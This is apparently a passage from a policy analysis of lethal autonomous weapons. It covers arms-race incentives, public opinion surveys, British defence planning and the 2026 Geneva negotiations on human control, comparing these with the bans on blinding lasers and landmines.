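A government can feel pressure to field autonomous weapons even if no rival has any that work. Paul Scharre argued in an interview with podcast host Rodriguez that armed forces do not necessarily want to take humans out of the loop, but that competition may push them to. He fears a "battlefield singularity", in which fighting becomes too fast and complex for humans to follow.

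Uncertainty about the rival is enough to create this pressure. Suppose a government can field a poorly tested weapon now or wait for a better one. It gains from fielding the weapon now if

q × L × r > C

Here q is the probability that the rival has a working weapon, L is the loss if the rival has one and the government has none, r is the share of L that deploying early would prevent, and C is the loss from accidents and wasted money. With L = 100, C = 10 and r = 1 (early deployment prevents the whole loss), the government should deploy early if q is above 10 per cent. The rival then sees the deployment, raises its own estimate that the government has a working weapon, and does the same. Both now have poorly tested weapons in service, although neither had a working one at the start.

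Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States expanded its own programmes. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few of these missiles. Autonomy is harder to check from a distance because it is mostly software, so two drones that look the same can differ in whether they need an operator.

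The reply is that an unreliable weapon gives no lead, which means that r is small in the formula. If the early weapon prevents a fifth of the loss, the government should wait unless it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to have a working weapon. If it prevents a twentieth, waiting is better however sure the government is that the rival has one.

This reply is correct about the battlefield but may not persuade a minister. Officials who overestimate the rival's weapon often have similar reasons to overestimate their own. An unreliable weapon may also deter an enemy who believes it works, and using it early produces data that help engineers improve it. These benefits justify experiments more easily than deployment near civilians. Britain could test an autonomous drone on a range, or train its software on Ukrainian combat data, without changing the rule on attacks.

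### What the public accepts

Ministers also have to consider voters. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence of public opinion. For the paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

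| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

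Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country. Otherwise, people made little distinction between the uses. Those who thought AI benefits society were the most supportive of military AI overall, and people who favoured using military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked to lower support mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system.

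People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One possible reason is that these respondents thought their country needed a dangerous technology because others would have it. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. Both results fit the argument from rivals, but they are correlations, and the researchers did not ask whether people would accept an autonomous weapon if an enemy used one first.

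The survey used only one example of each kind of use, so it cannot fully separate the effect of autonomy from that of the particular example. People might have been more willing to accept a lethal system that shoots down missiles than one that destroys "enemy units", a phrase that suggests soldiers. The sample did not include Russia, Ukraine or Israel, which have recent experience of war with such technology.

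### Whether opinion has constrained Britain

British officials pay attention to public opinion. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence warned that it could lose public consent if it mishandled the risks of AI. A Lords committee had asked the government to study public attitudes and to secure democratic support. In its 2024 reply, the government said that only a safe and responsible approach would fit "the values of the British public", according to Computer Weekly.

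Public concern may help explain why successive governments have kept the promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. But no minister is known to have cancelled or postponed a weapon because of public opposition, and the ministry awarded contracts for AI targeting software to 26 companies in January 2026. A flexible rule makes it easier to reassure the public, because ministers can promise human involvement without promising that a person will approve each attack.

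Few people seem to have made the issue a priority. Bailey's petition *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, published on Parliament's website on 16 October 2026, also called for meaningful human control over every use of force. By early November it had 212 signatures, about 2 per cent of the 10,000 needed for a government reply. Many people may never have heard of the petition, so the count is a poor measure of public opinion. But the petition put little visible pressure on ministers deciding whether to change the rule.

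### What sets the date for British weapons

In *The Defence Investment Plan*, the UK Ministry of Defence set aside more than £5 billion over four years for uncrewed and autonomous systems. It also acknowledged that 47 of the 49 major projects the government inherited in 2024 were late or over budget. A rule about autonomous weapons isn't needed to explain problems this widespread. The plan was long delayed, and the ministry will now start new work only when it can show that it has the money. The ministry also calls a shortage of computing power a critical limit on modern military capability.

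Ordinary regulation is another obstacle. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry was still working out with the Defence Maritime Regulator how to regulate and classify these vessels. A navy may need to settle such questions before a ship can sail without a crew, even if the ship is unarmed. These questions are part of T_rules, but dropping the requirement for human involvement in attacks would not settle them.

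| British weapon or project | Position in 2026 | Would dropping the 2022 rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence of ships against very fast missiles | The ministry used it as an example of what the rule allows | No |
| Uncrewed missile ships | The navy wants a prototype in service by 2030, and the rules for classifying uncrewed vessels are unfinished | Probably not |
| AI-enabled drone swarms | A new task force is developing them in stages of six to nine months | Not yet, as they are still in development |
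| Weapons that attack without suitable limits on target, time or area | No British programme is publicly known | Possibly, if the rule discouraged anyone from proposing one |

The 2022 rule was therefore probably not delaying any known British weapon in 2026, but it could delay the swarms. Taskforce RAID, which is developing them, has £100 million over four years for all its work on AI, and reports directly to the head of the armed forces so that it can move quickly. Once a swarm works, the ministry will have to decide how large an area it may search without a supervisor, and for how long. The rule does not set these limits, and officials may take a long time to agree on them because they have never had to apply the rule to such a weapon.

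## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Britain and the United States can each change their own rules on autonomous weapons without other countries' agreement. Since 2013, states have been discussing common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

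### How one state can block a treaty

The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. A country that joins the convention does not have to accept every protocol, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that accepted it.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a protocol that all the others want. More than 95 countries supported a treaty at the November conference, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reported by A News. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 members would be enough to adopt a protocol.

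### Thirteen years of talks

Many diplomats thought the convention suited the subject because it had already produced a ban on blinding lasers. The International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* reports that few delegates at the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 knew much about autonomous weapons, so experts first had to explain them. In 2016 the members created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans cannot hand responsibility for obeying it to machines (Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained*).

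In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023). It then had three years, with 30 days of formal meetings, to draft the elements of a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

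Disputes about procedure also took up time. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia refused to confirm the rules for the members' annual meeting in November 2024 unless they restricted the role of observers, so the meeting had to go ahead informally. The next annual meeting, in November 2025, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

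Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). WILPF reports that more than 70 states, including a group of African states, had taken this position by the end of the March 2026 session. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. A December 2024 resolution had received 166 votes, but Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* notes that the resolution arranged only two days of informal talks, which was easier to support.

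### What the experts agreed about human control

The experts finished their report, which begins with a definition, in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The UN's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Before the report's adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that the final wording should be read as referring to what a weapon can do, not the purpose it was designed for, according to the UN transcript. The Super aEgis II gun turret would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if its owner always keeps it in the mode that needs human approval.

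The chair also explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning the attack choose only a type of target and the weapon finds examples, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction. A Brimstone missile that searches an area for any tank would fall within the Geneva definition, but a drone that only follows a truck chosen by its pilot would not.

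A few days later, In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting, which the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. He said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and that it also requires users to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The Red Cross welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer accountability for an attack to a machine.

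The report does not appear to require a human in the loop. Italy said people exercise their role "directly or indirectly", and Turkey said the text does not require constant direct control and sets no new legal standard. These are the two countries' own interpretations, but Turkey's objection would have blocked any stricter rule. A commander who limits a weapon's targets and area before launch could therefore satisfy the text. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the word "human" to modify "control" as well as "judgment", perhaps because control alone could mean control by software.

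The group dropped several stricter provisions to reach consensus. Norway, Ireland and Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable, and that people be able to trace how a weapon reached a decision. Norway also regretted losing a rule that a human must authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted losing legal reviews of weapons after modification. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a UN transcript of the final week, records why in den Bosch deleted a paragraph that had covered manufacturing, among other things. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations they already had.

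Articles of War, a blog on military law, concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law. The criticism is largely fair, although the common definition is new and would save time in any later negotiation.

### The decision of November 2026

The review conference ran from 16 November until just before 5 a.m. on 21 November and gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, with a binding protocol as one option. According to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that compares the press reports, the decision refers to the "elaboration" of an instrument because some countries rejected the word "negotiate".

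"Elaborate" was not a new word. The UN (2022) and the UN (2025) reproduce the two previous mandates.

| Decision | The experts' task | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Not specified |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | "elaborate by consensus" an instrument | Experts to recommend it in 2028 |

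The experts' task has become more definite each time, from measures to elements and then to an instrument. But they still work by consensus, so one state can block them from recommending a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted such an instrument finished by the end of 2026.

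### Who wanted what

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Mother Jones reports that the Red Cross wanted such rules drafted within a year. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to value these weapons, supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

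The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that voluntary rules are quicker to agree on and easier to revise when the technology moves on, whereas a treaty would leave members and non-members under different law. It also said autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Banner and Backbone found no test data supporting that claim in the coverage it reviewed.

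Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. Russia considered existing law sufficient, and its procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately filibustered in November, whereas the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept.

Press reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. According to Banner and Backbone, the Guardian put them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while National Public Radio counted them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Their own statements at the September meeting were less definite than either account. France said the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but promised to work towards one that everyone could support. Germany wanted to advance work on "a meaningful instrument"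 and did not ask for binding rules. Neither statement suggests firm opposition to a treaty, though both countries may have changed their positions by November.

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as the states that consider it sufficient say, but lawyers who accept the same rules of distinction and proportionality disagree about whether a commander can weigh civilian harm in advance. Austria warned that countries would develop a "myriad" of interpretations, and the Red Cross wants guidance specific enough for the people who design and use the weapons. Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually but argued for waiting, saying that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

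### Whether the talks have changed any weapon

No government is publicly known to have cancelled, redesigned or refused to export an autonomous weapon because of the Geneva talks, but some may have, since such decisions are often secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that pressure from civil society had made these weapons politically sensitive, and some projects may never have started for that reason. But that pressure came from campaigns and public debate as well as from the talks.

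National policies also offer little evidence of delay. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, a year before states agreed to hold the talks. It added a limit on the area of an attack in January 2023, four months before the Geneva experts concluded that states should limit the scope of operations. Britain's 2022 rule and the Geneva drafts both use the phrase "context-appropriate", but that does not show which influenced the other. China did write its description of unacceptable weapons for the talks, but that description rules out very little.

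Several states have tried to keep the talks from slowing development. Turkey put on record that nothing in the experts' report should affect research or industry, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The convention's members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The International Institute for Peace writes that states outlawed these weapons before anyone had fully developed them. In the same month, the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that was officially meant to disable optical sights but could also damage soldiers' eyes. In this case, a rule, or the expectation of one, probably kept a weapon out of service.

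The ban on blinding lasers was relatively easy to accept because armies lost little by it. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable equipment. Software that selects targets is harder to give up because it may let a force keep fighting under jamming or with far fewer operators. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) gives this military value as one of the main reasons regulation is difficult, though it argues that the risks outweigh the military benefits.

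Anti-personnel landmines were already in wide use when states adopted a treaty against them in 1997, so the treaty could get armies to stop laying them and destroy their stocks, but it could not delay their arrival. Its supporters negotiated it outside the convention, where no single country could block it. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to National Public Radio. Banner and Backbone infers that a binding rule can influence even a country that rejects it. This is plausible, but American commanders also had other reasons to avoid mines, including the danger to their own troops.

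A treaty's influence can also fade when a threat grows. The United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning them because of the danger from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, and compliance would be harder to check because autonomy is mostly software.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) has suggested the UN General Assembly as another place to negotiate, since it can decide by majority vote. A treaty made there could influence countries that don't join it, as the landmine treaty did, but those might include the countries that build most of the autonomous weapons.

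### How an expected rule affects investment

A company may decide not to develop a new weapon because it does not know whether states will ban it. Suppose development costs $100 million and sales would bring in $180 million. If the company sees a 50 per cent chance of a ban that would end all sales, it expects only $90 million in revenue and does not invest. If states instead agree on a clear rule that requires a stop function costing another $20 million, the company can invest $120 million and bring in $180 million. It would make more with no rule at all, but a known rule is better for investment than uncertainty about a future one.

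The prospect of a ban can also lead a government to deploy a weapon sooner. A government that expects a treaty in 2029 might pay to field a weapon in 2028 instead of 2030, in the hope that negotiators will exempt weapons already in use. The weapon would then get less testing, which would make accidents more likely.

Neither effect is documented for autonomous weapons. UNODA's (2026) list of events for the September session includes one for investors, organised by Stop Killer Robots, so campaigners evidently think investors matter, but this does not show that any investor withdrew money. A Russian or American manufacturer has little reason to fear a Geneva ban, because its government can block a protocol or stay out of it. The risk is greater for companies in countries such as Belgium or Austria, which would probably join a protocol.

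### Which weapons a treaty could delay

The Geneva talks had produced no binding rule by the end of 2026, so abandoning them would not have brought any known weapon into service sooner. Even if the talks succeeded, a new protocol would take years to have legal effect. The protocol on blinding laser weapons took effect in July 1998, almost three years after its adoption. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from late 2031, and only to the countries that had joined.

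Its effect would depend on whether states kept to what the experts agreed or added the Red Cross's proposals. In ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would allow the others to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars, and not a bridge or house that soldiers are using. The table shows how the two approaches would probably apply.

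| Use of a weapon | The experts' agreed elements | With the Red Cross's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| A missile searches a set area for tanks | Allowed if its users can foresee the effects and obey the law | Allowed under similar limits |
| A drone chooses a bridge that enemy troops are using | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Prohibited |
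| A gun turret fires by itself at soldiers | Allowed where its users can obey the law | Prohibited |

The experts' elements would add little to the obstacles that manufacturers already face, because existing law prohibits weapons that cannot be used in compliance with it. The Red Cross's proposals could become the main limit on deploying some weapons in countries that accepted them. Engineers could meet the ban on unpredictable weapons by building and testing more predictable ones, but the ban on targeting people would still keep the turret's automatic mode out of use even if the software never mistook a farmer for a soldier.
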